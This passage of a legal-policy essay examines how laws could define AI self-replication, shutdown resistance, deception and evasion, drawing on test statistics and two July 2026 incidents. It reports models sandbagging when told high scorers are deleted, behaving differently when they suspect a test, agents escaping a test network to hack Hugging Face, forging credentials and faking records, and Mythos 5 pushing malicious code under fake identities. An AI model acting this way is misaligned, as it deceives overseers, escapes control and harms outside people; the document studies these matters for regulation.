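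Thorstad defines the problem of designing an agent that shuts down on request "in circumstances *C*", because the right behaviour may depend on the situation. A statutory test would have to specify *C*, including what the agent has been told, what its task is and what would happen if it stopped.

### Drawing the line at a percentage

Suppose a law bans any system that completes the Palisade replication test in at least 20 per cent of runs. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, or 19 per cent, so it would be legal, but one more success would have raised its rate to 21 per cent and made it illegal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 10 to 33 per cent, so the result doesn't establish whether that rate is above or below 20 per cent. A regulator would need about 1,500 runs to estimate a rate near 20 per cent to within two percentage points.

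The same law would need a rule on whether to count runs in which the model refuses. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, and in 15 per cent of all runs. Only the first rate exceeds the threshold. The first rate is better for a ban on capability, because Air and colleagues found that models refused inconsistently and that rewording the request could get round refusals. There is a reasonable case for using the second rate in a law on systems as sold, because refusals are a working safeguard in those systems.

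Small samples also make tests of propensity imprecise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs when AISI tested it in July 2026. That is 21 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 11 to 35 per cent.

A test in which nothing happens is harder still to interpret. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

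(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the usual statistical bound.

GPT-5.1 had no successes in 85 runs, so its true success rate could still be as high as 3/85, or about 3.5 per cent. At that rate, an agent with ten attempts would have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

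More runs would lower the bound but cost more. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a success. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and that a server able to run the larger Qwen model cost $5 to $8 an hour. If every run took that long on one such server, 3,000 runs would cost roughly $7,500 to $24,000, which a regulator could afford. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would cost a thousand times as much, and the result would apply to only one version of one model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising compute costs and the pace of development were already straining evaluators.

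The bound covers only the conditions tested, and the choice of conditions can matter more than the number of runs. In the control condition of the Claude 3 Opus experiment, the exfiltration rate was 0.5 per cent. A regulator who ran only that condition 85 times would have had about a two-thirds chance of seeing no exfiltration. The regulator would also have missed the other condition, in which the model exfiltrated its weights in at least a third of trials. Listing the required scenarios in the statute would only partly solve this, because a developer can train its model to behave well in those scenarios.

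### How hard the testers try

A model's measured capability also depends on how testers elicit it. AISI compared leading models that used basic scaffolding with the best agents that outside developers had built on such models. In late 2024, the better scaffolding raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent. The gap had narrowed by the time of the Trends Report. AISI acknowledged that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

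The replication results probably also underestimate what the models can do. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tailor the scaffolding to particular Qwen models. In their set-up, one agent broke into the server and then started a second to do the copying. In runs without a refusal, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server 64 per cent of the time, but the second agent found the model's files only 26 per cent of the time. Runs that failed after the handover usually did so because the agent ran out of working memory for text or a file transfer timed out. A longer time limit might therefore have raised the score without any change to the model.

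A failed attempt may therefore reflect only the testers' methods. A law that cleared systems based on failed attempts would have to state how much effort is enough, as the EU's Code does, and a better-equipped team might still get a different result later.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests that elicit a system's capabilities assume that the system is trying to perform well. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to the paper, the model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

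Models could learn of a statutory threshold during training, because the public text they are trained on would include the law and commentary on it. It is unknown whether this would change how a model behaves in a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests for spontaneous underperformance and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about doing badly on purpose. In a few records, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

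Recognition of tests has since become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own November 2026 assessment used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed records of simulated situations, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of records for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

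cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, gives some idea of the size. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put it in an environment where it could cheat on a task, and it did so in 34 per cent of runs. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a behavioural benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and cheating is a different behaviour from self-replication. But if a law drew its line at 20 per cent, Fable 5.2 would pass an announced test and fail an unannounced one.

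A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real. A regulator would need that rule because a developer could otherwise explain away almost any failed test by citing the model's suspicions.

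### Whether the science can support a threshold

Two broad assessments that predate most of these results were cautious. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. In their 2025 playbook on loss of control, Stix and colleagues declined to discuss capability thresholds or how likely any particular capability was to lead to a loss of control. They instead classified outcomes by how many people an event affects and how hard it is to stop.

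Some of this caution no longer applies to measuring replication. In 2025 a regulator had scores for separate steps and had to guess whether they showed an ability to self-replicate. Since May 2026 there has been a public test with a clear criterion for passing, a working copy on another machine, and some models have passed it repeatedly. A legislature could define a threshold as a given number of such copies in a fixed number of runs. The definition would be somewhat arbitrary, but a court could apply it.

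The link between that score and real danger is no clearer than it was when Stix and colleagues set it aside. An agent that copies itself onto an undefended server might fail against any competent security team. Propensity has become harder to measure since the two assessments, because a model that suspects a test in nearly every case leaves evaluators with few runs in which it behaves as if unobserved.

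Air and colleagues point out that developers have meanwhile stopped using replication as a trigger for their own safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy at first required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. Anthropic demoted the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. These changes may be justified, since copying is only one step towards harm and other abilities may matter more. But they came while measured success at replication was rising quickly, and companies can change voluntary thresholds much more easily than a statute.

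Regulators could also look for copies after release. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the options and draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields from AI security to open-source intelligence. It finds a large gap between laboratory testing and monitoring in real use. It rates the feasibility of spotting unexpected replication as low using public data, but high for a regulator with access to non-public records. That access would help most with agents that run on commercial cloud services. A copy on privately owned hardware leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find, and the smaller Qwen model that copied itself in a third of its runs needs only a single A100 processor.

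## The July 2026 incidents under each legal definition

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test network and into Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project during an AISI test. The legal definitions can be applied to these two real events, although neither involved every behaviour the drafters had in mind.

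### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability, on several models without the safeguards it applies to its products. The test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found flaws in a shared service, reached the internet through it and began looking for ways to cheat. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, accounting for roughly 5 per cent of the activity according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

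OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' records for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, gives the most careful count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gives the same figures, but its *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to "thousands" of agents working together, which seems to be a mistake.

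The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The company says its customers' data was unaffected. It mentions no injuries and gives no estimate of the cost.

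Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July. An OpenAI team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant that discovery was.

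The agents' goal is less clear than the first reports suggested. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, and OpenAI at first said they were searching for the answers. METR found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, and the two organisations agreed on its seven questions, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the accuracy of OpenAI's report.

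OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying its own weights or resisting shutdown, and it includes no clear case of spawning. One agent handed its work to a successor with a larger budget, but OpenAI had launched both.

### Mythos 5 and the software project

UK AISI's test was a hacking challenge on a simulated network, run 122 times with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

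In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found that no harm resulted, and it ended every run within an hour of the first alert. But it wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

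It is unclear whether the model took the maintainer for a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample they observed, although when asked directly it often said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (95 per cent confidence interval: about 4 to 30 per cent).

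OpenAI says the task prompt identified which networks were in scope. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, and that an error in some prompts led them to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. This makes the behaviour easier to explain, but Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had the necessary instructions.

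### Five texts, two events

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on either event under any of the texts below. The European Commission has demanded information from both companies but has announced no finding. The outcomes in this table are therefore interpretations. The Canadian brief never became law, and the American ban is only a proposal.

| Text | Break-in at Hugging Face | Mythos 5's attack | Words that decide it |
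|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian brief of 2023 | Banned system | Banned system, probably | "without explicit instruction"; "able" |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No ban | Possible breach, if the test had taken place in the EU | "distort" and "use" |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control and a reportable breach | Arguable loss of control, probably no report due | "reliably" and "serious" |
| California's SB 53 | Possibly reportable, if a model exceeded 10^26 operations | Not reportable | "against the frontier developer" |
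| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dangerous capability, leading to a ban or supervised removal | The same | "broad range" |

### Under the Canadian brief

OpenAI's research model fits the clause on autonomous resource acquisition, which covers a system able to control resources such as computing power without explicit instruction. The agents took over servers at Hugging Face and a cluster at OpenAI without being told to. OpenAI had told them to hack only a piece of software inside the test, and at least one agent noted this distinction in its reasoning.

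The clause on active deception fits the incidents less well because it concerns lying to people. METR found faked records of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7 per cent), but when agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A malicious code submission with a misleading description was representative of the most severe cases. One such case might be enough to meet a clause about what a system is able to do.

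Mythos 5's fake identities are a much clearer example of active deception. Although the maintainer saw through them in the test, a model that can run several false identities at once will probably fool somebody less careful. The failed attempt is therefore a weak defence against the claim that the model can deceive. It would be a stronger defence under the clauses on copying or shutdown, where a failed attempt may mean that the system can't do it.

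The brief would forbid possession, so a company in Canada with either model would be in breach before any agent attacked anyone, and would remain in breach afterwards while it kept the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and restricted access to it, which preserves the evidence but leaves the company in possession. It would have to delete the model or persuade the proposed commission, beyond a reasonable doubt, that keeping it was safe and in the public interest. A government tester in AISI's position would also be liable if it held the weights, because the brief has no exception for public bodies. If the tester only had access to a copy on the developer's servers, it would probably not be liable.

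### Under Article 5

The EU's ban on manipulation does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the agents did more damage there than Mythos 5 did. The ban applies only when a system distorts a person's decision, and breaking into a server does not do that. The agents also forged administrator credentials on an OpenAI system, but the credentials deceived software rather than a person.

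Mythos 5's conduct comes closer to falling under the ban. It used a deceptive technique to influence a specific decision, the approval of its code, and people who installed the project could have suffered significant harm. The maintainer's refusal would not rule out liability, because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and an authority does not have to prove that anyone's decision changed. Whether the model thought its target was a simulation probably does not matter either, since deception can count under the Commission's guidelines even if nobody intended it.

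It is hard to identify anyone who broke the law. Article 5 applies to whoever sells, puts into service or uses a system, and AISI was the user. If a laboratory in Paris had run the same test, it might have been in breach. It would cite the exclusion for testing, but that ends once a system is on the market, and Mythos 5 was already available by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The laboratory could reply that it tested a configuration nobody can buy, as AISI says of its own test. Anthropic would have a better defence than the laboratory, because it did not choose the task or open the connection to the internet.

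AISI's test took place in Britain. The AI Act can apply to foreign organisations if people use a system's output in the EU, so the maintainer's location might matter. But a case against a British government body seems very unlikely.

### Under the EU's Code of Practice

The break-in meets the Code's definition of loss of control, which is the loss of people's ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. From 8 to 19 July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did work that nobody had assigned and that the security team had not noticed. OpenAI could still stop the runs once it knew about them, but losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and it had lost the ability to reliably direct the agents. Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, this was not a loss of control, because regaining control was not extremely costly.

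The break-in would also count as a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks as well as stolen weights. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so the Code's five-day deadline expired on 25 July. The company notified the EU, according to Euractiv. Counting from discovery is fair to a developer that watches its agents closely, but it also gives more time to a developer with poor monitoring. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

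OpenAI's best argument against legal liability is that it never intended to release the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that argument because it was apparently already on the market. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) contrasts it with the "even more capable model that hasn't been released". Sol's agents were also the ones that copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. The Commission's clearest authority over the incident may therefore come from Sol, even though it accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. OpenAI could still argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct in July, because the power to impose fines began on 2 August.

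How the Code's definition applies to Mythos 5 depends on the word "reliably". AISI could shut the model down at any time, but the replays suggest that correcting its course did not always work. That evidence is limited because the researchers put their instruction not to attack in a summary of the model's earlier work, and they acknowledge that a user would more often put it in the prompt.

Anthropic probably did not owe the EU an incident report, because the attack failed and hurt nobody. Under the Code, the attack would be a near miss, which matters only for the company's next risk assessment and possibly its report to the AI Office. AISI has no duties under the Code because it does not develop models.

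### Under California's SB 53

The published accounts report no deaths or injuries, so both events could be reportable only under the clause on deceiving the developer. OpenAI's incident is a close case. The agents broke through a network restriction, which subverts a control but not necessarily by deception. They also faked records to fool a scoring program, which is deceptive, but a scoring program is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. The forged administrator credentials are the best evidence of both deception and subverting a control, because the agents used them to pass as someone OpenAI trusted.

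The exception for evaluations would not help OpenAI much, because ExploitGym tests hacking and was not designed to elicit deception. The state would find it harder to prove the last element, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI would find it somewhat hard to deny after calling the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss of control is possible.

All of this depends on whether the models are frontier models, which the statute defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI describes the research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sam McCandlish is right that the 10^26 threshold left the incident outside regulation, OpenAI did not have to report it to California. If he is wrong and the clause applies, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days or risk a penalty of up to $1 million. Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI reported it,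 because the reports are confidential.

Mythos 5's attack is a simpler case. The model deceived a volunteer maintainer, not Anthropic, so Anthropic had nothing to report even if the model exceeded the compute threshold. Anthropic would probably still have had nothing to report if the maintainer had approved the code, as long as nobody was hurt.

### Under the American bills

The sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities, and both models attempted one. The sponsors' accounts differ on whether the Act would ban the models outright or require supervised removal of that capability.

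Neither event shows that a model is a superintelligence. Skill at hacking alone is not a "broad range" of human abilities, and a break-in at one company falls far short of disempowering humanity. The models have considerable abilities beyond hacking, and a prosecutor would need evidence about those.

OpenAI and Anthropic would be the obvious defendants as developers. The sponsors unveiled the bill two months after the incidents, and the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so the bill could apply only to what the companies did after it became law. A company that kept developing such a model then could be dissolved, and the people responsible could go to prison.

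The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover either incident, because it excludes structured testing and both incidents began in structured tests. A court could decide that OpenAI's test ended when the agents left its network, so the exclusion no longer applied. That argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because AISI had made internet access part of the test. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would cover both incidents, since both sets of agents operated beyond their intended scope, but that finding would not trigger a reporting duty or shutdown order.

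### Poor containment or a forbidden ability

A developer could object, with a good deal of evidence, that these events prove only that two organisations ran careless tests. AISI left the internet connected and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on ExploitGym. In its later experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut the rate at which the model compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude models reached real systems, all in tests that one outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed millions of flagged transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

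Advocates of capability bans can reply that a definition based on ability does not depend on whose mistake let the system out. The model had the same abilities the day before the test, and would have had them even if the network had contained it. The reply is especially strong for OpenAI's agents, because they escaped by finding previously unknown flaws, so their ability helped cause the containment failure. According to Axios, researchers think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

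The objection is stronger for Mythos 5. AISI stresses that the agent did not escape from its secure environment, and the most serious behaviour was writing code, opening accounts and lying, all of which many models can do. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their replay on seven models, and six frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test more often. A law on propensity might distinguish Opus 5.5 from the others, but a law on ability would not, because a model that declines to write a deceptive message to a maintainer can presumably still write one.

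OpenAI's incident also raises the question of whether the law should measure the ability of a single agent or of a group. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the group. A regulator who tested one agent at a time might have found no ability to break into Hugging Face, but 700 copies of the same model would still have broken in together.

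## Why these capabilities are hard to define in a statute

Whether the July incidents broke a given rule often depended on a single word, such as "able" or "reliably". Better drafting can fix some of these words, but others are hard to replace because copying, buying computing power and staying switched on are also routine for ordinary software.

### Ordinary software that copies itself

A nightly backup copies a company's files and programs to another machine. Cloud services start new instances of a program when traffic rises, and trading programs buy assets without human approval for each purchase. A failover system, which keeps a service running when a server fails, is built to resist being stopped. A law limited to AI would probably exclude the simple scripts that do such work but cover an AI agent that a firm assigns the same jobs.

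The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal by campaigners for international prohibitions, drew the same complaint. One commenter objected that a ban on self-replication could cover evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and select among them, and that engineers design some control systems never to turn off. Another replied that people can stop any of today's systems with a few commands or by cutting the power, and that the copying stays contained. The reply is mostly right about the danger, but a court would apply the words of the ban, so the text has to exclude contained copying explicitly.

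Drafters usually narrow a ban on self-copying with the words "without authorisation". Suppose an AI agent runs a shop's website and starts 40 copies of itself on a busy day. The shop's instruction to keep the site fast arguably authorised those copies, but it would then also authorise the 4,000 copies the agent starts when it misreads the traffic. Requiring approval for each copy would solve this, but the shop would have to approve 40 requests on its busiest day. A better rule would require the authorisation to state a maximum number of copies, a time limit and a budget, so that the first copy over the maximum is a breach.

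The clause must also specify whose authorisation counts. If the operator's is enough, a criminal who tells an agent to spread to 10,000 hacked computers has authorised every copy. If the law instead requires consent from the owner of the receiving machine, it covers the hacked computers but misses an agent that rents a server without its operator's approval, because the hosting company agreed to the rental. The clause therefore needs to require consent from both the system's operator and the machine's owner.

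The other common qualifier, "outside the owner's control", exempts backups and automatic scaling on a firm's own machines, but it also exempts an agent that takes over those machines. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If they had installed copies of themselves there, the copies would have been on hardware that OpenAI owned and, at least formally, controlled.

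### The scientists' red lines

Two international statements have each tried to state these limits in a single sentence. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at a meeting in Beijing. Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Andrew Yao attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Its organisers offered examples but endorsed none, and left the definitions to later talks.

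| Behaviour | Beijing statement (2024) | Examples with the Global Call (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | No system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | No systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" |
| Creating other systems | Counts as copying if the new systems have "similar or greater abilities" | No separate example |
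| Gaining power | No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | No separate example |
| Resisting shutdown | No separate line | No systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost" |

The Beijing wording on copying requires a person to help as well as approve. Under a literal reading, an agent that copies itself after its manager clicks "approve" violates it, because the manager did not also help. The 2025 wording drops the assistance requirement, so a click is enough even if the manager no longer reads the requests.

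Both versions are also ambiguous about what a system must be unable to do. A system may be "able" to copy itself without approval because it has the skill, or because nothing in its set-up blocks an unapproved copy. A statute would have to choose between these meanings. The developer of a good coding agent can hardly comply with a ban on the skill, but can comply with the second meaning by adding an approval step that the agent cannot bypass.

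The Beijing rule on creating other systems exempts weaker ones, so a leading agent could launch 500 less capable agents without breaking it. That gap is significant after July, when a group of agents achieved more than one of them probably could have alone. Unlike the rule on copying, which covers ability, the rule on gaining power covers only actions, so an agent that could take over a bank's servers but has not tried would comply.

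Read literally, the termination example would ban all models with public weights if people ever lost control of them, and perhaps before, because nobody can immediately terminate every copy. The organisers may not have intended this, since *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the call's French-language version, lists developers of downloadable models, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, among its signatories.

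The Global Call's organisers describe red lines on "behaviors" as limits on what AI systems "can do", which mixes conduct with capability. The World Economic Forum (2025) uses the same term for acts, such as "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". These are statements of principle, and loose wording may have helped people from rival countries to sign them. But the organisers expect national governments to turn an agreement into domestic law. A government that copied the examples into a criminal statute would also copy their ambiguities.

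### What a system is "capable of"

Canadian courts have already had to decide what "capable" means in a ban on dangerous objects. The Criminal Code prohibited firearms "capable of firing bullets in rapid succession" with one pull of the trigger. In *R. v. Hasselwander* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a semi-automatic Uzi, which could not do this as manufactured but was easy to adapt. The judges held, three to two, that the ban covered the Uzi and any other weapon that someone could convert to fire this way in a fairly short time and with relative ease. They reasoned that if "capable" meant "immediately capable", an owner could escape the ban by removing one part from a machine gun.

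In *Special Missions Group Limited v. The Deputy Minister of National Revenue*, the Canadian International Trade Tribunal considered 1,580 imported firearms, most of them AK-47 rifles. The tribunal treated them as prohibited because witnesses testified that the parts for turning them back into automatic weapons were readily available and that the job took little time.

A court would probably read "able" in an AI statute in a similar way. This reading would stop a developer from calling an agent harmless after disabling its internet access on the day of an inspection. It would also leave the ban without a fixed scope because a model, unlike a rifle that accepts a limited set of parts, works with any software that someone writes for it. An agent that cannot edit its shutdown script in January may be able to in June because a third party has published better scaffolding, though its developer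 has changed nothing.

A drafter can limit the inquiry by specifying the time, tools and budget allowed for bringing out the ability. The test might be whether a competent engineer could do it within 40 hours, with $10,000 and tools on public sale on the day the system was supplied. These figures are arbitrary, but they ensure that both sides argue about the same experiment. They also exempt an ability that takes 60 hours to bring out, even though the extra time would not deter a determined criminal group.

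### Words that imply intent

"Deceive", "evade" and "refuse" describe what people do on purpose. A prosecutor who had to prove that a model meant to mislead its reviewer could use the model's written reasoning, if any exists. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, warns that systems can manipulate the evidence used to decide whether to stop them, and notes that researchers consider readable reasoning a fragile safeguard. A developer could also argue that a model has no intentions at all, which a criminal court is poorly suited to decide.

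Cars raised a simpler version of the problem. Managers and engineers were behind Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, as Perez points out, whereas an AI agent may hide its actions without anyone having planned it. American emissions rules avoid most questions of purpose by defining a "defeat device" by its effect, as one that makes pollution controls less effective in normal driving. The same approach works fairly well for AI.

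| Word | Observable version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | The system reports an action that its activity records contradict, and a reviewer relies on the report | Covers honest mistakes and misses a misleading silence |
| Evade monitoring | The system deletes, alters or bypasses a record that its operator requires | Covers an agent that removes patients' names from a log to protect their privacy |
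| Refuse shutdown | A process is still running 60 seconds after a valid stop command, because of something the system changed | Misses an agent that persuades its operator not to give the command |

The Beijing statement similarly defines deception by its effect on people, without reference to the system's intent. It would prohibit a system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. But this effect depends partly on the people, so a developer whose staff misread every test could be in breach with a model that a more careful company would understand.

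A statute could also define evasion by comparing how a system behaves when it expects monitoring with how it behaves when it does not. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when told in a note that the task was part of a benchmark, so it would violate a rule against differences of more than 20 percentage points. The previous version cheated more often in both conditions but would comply with the rule, because the note barely changed its rate. A statute that used this comparison would therefore still need to limit the bad conduct itself as well.

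The effect of a shutdown requirement also depends on which part of the system it covers. A model only produces output, and Perez stresses that a separate program turns that output into action. A model that writes "I will not shut down" has not prevented shutdown if the program ends its process anyway. The observable version in the table therefore applies to the whole system, so a developer can comply by fixing the program without changing the model.

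### Vagueness and overbreadth in Canada

The shutdown clause in the 2023 Canadian brief would ban systems able to "avoid or prevent" attempts to stop them. If Parliament enacted it with prison as a penalty, a defendant could argue that it is too vague to be constitutional. Section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows the state to take away a person's liberty only in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice, and a vague law violates those principles.

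The test for unconstitutional vagueness comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society et al. (No. 2)* (1992). The accused faced charges of conspiring to lessen competition "unduly". The trial court quashed the charges, partly because it found that word vague, but the appeal court and then the Supreme Court upheld the law. The Supreme Court held that a law is unconstitutionally vague only when its wording is too imprecise to offer "sufficient guidance for legal debate". According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 7*, the doctrine is meant to give citizens fair notice and to limit officials' discretion in enforcing the law. Courts applying the test read the words in their full context.

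The shutdown clause would probably pass the test, which requires only enough guidance for a legal debate. A prosecutor could argue that the hospital monitor that switches to battery power and asks a nurse to confirm a shutdown "avoids" an attempt to stop it. The manufacturer could answer that asking a question only delays the attempt, and that Parliament was concerned with machines that escape human control. Both sides could cite *Hasselwander* on the meaning of "able".

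The precedents also favour the government. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Interpreting Section 7 of the Charter* (2008) says it is hard to imagine many situations in which a court would strike down a law for vagueness, and reports that some commentators think even the vaguest laws could support legal debate. York University's *Fair Notice and Womens Reproductive Rights* (2013) discusses *R. v. Levkovic*, in which the Supreme Court repeated that people should avoid "borderline" conduct or accept the risk. A developer of coding agents might reply that borderline conduct is found throughout its industry.

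The defence's best argument on vagueness is that the clause would be new. Canadian judges had been applying "unduly" to cartels since the early twentieth century, so the pharmacies had decades of decisions to consult. The Beijing statement's ban on "unduly" gaining power uses the same word, but there would be no such decisions to draw on. Established usage in other industries does not help much either. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean a skid in the car industry, a departure from the flight path in aviation and a missing radioactive source in nuclear regulation.

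Overbreadth is a more serious threat to the clause. A law is overbroad if it makes sense in part but also covers conduct that has no connection with its purpose. The Department of Justice describes the analysis as qualitative, so an overbroad effect on one person can be enough, although some decisions have used the more lenient standard of whether a law goes further than is reasonably necessary. If the purpose of the clause is to prevent loss of control, jailing the maker of the hospital monitor does not serve that purpose. The government could argue that exceptions would let dangerous systems avoid the ban, but a court might ask why it did not at least exempt medical devices.

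The 2023 brief also left out a mental element, an omission the Charter would not allow. According to the Department of Justice Canada, an offence punishable by imprisonment must at least allow the accused to show due diligence. A true crime, which carries more stigma, requires at least a marked departure from what a reasonable person would do. A company that tested its agent carefully and missed an unexpected ability would therefore have a defence, whether or not Parliament wrote one into the statute.

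### Legal certainty in the European Union

The EU's principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough that people know their obligations and can foresee the consequences of their acts. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights adds that nobody can be found guilty of an offence for an act that was legal at the time. The rules do not have to be perfectly precise. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket manager's conviction for selling products reserved for pharmacies, although the law defined medicines in fairly general terms. The judges expected a professional to take special care and to get legal advice if necessary.

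Providers of AI agents are professionals with lawyers, so EU courts would probably accept the words "avoid or prevent" as clear enough too, especially if the European Commission published guidelines with examples. The word "able" is more open to challenge there. A provider who sells an agent in January cannot foresee the scaffolding that someone will publish in June, and a fine for what the agent can do with that scaffolding would look much like punishment for an act that was legal at the time. Basing the test on the tools available on the day of sale would remove most of this problem, but the regulator would then need another power, such as a recall, for agents that become dangerous later.

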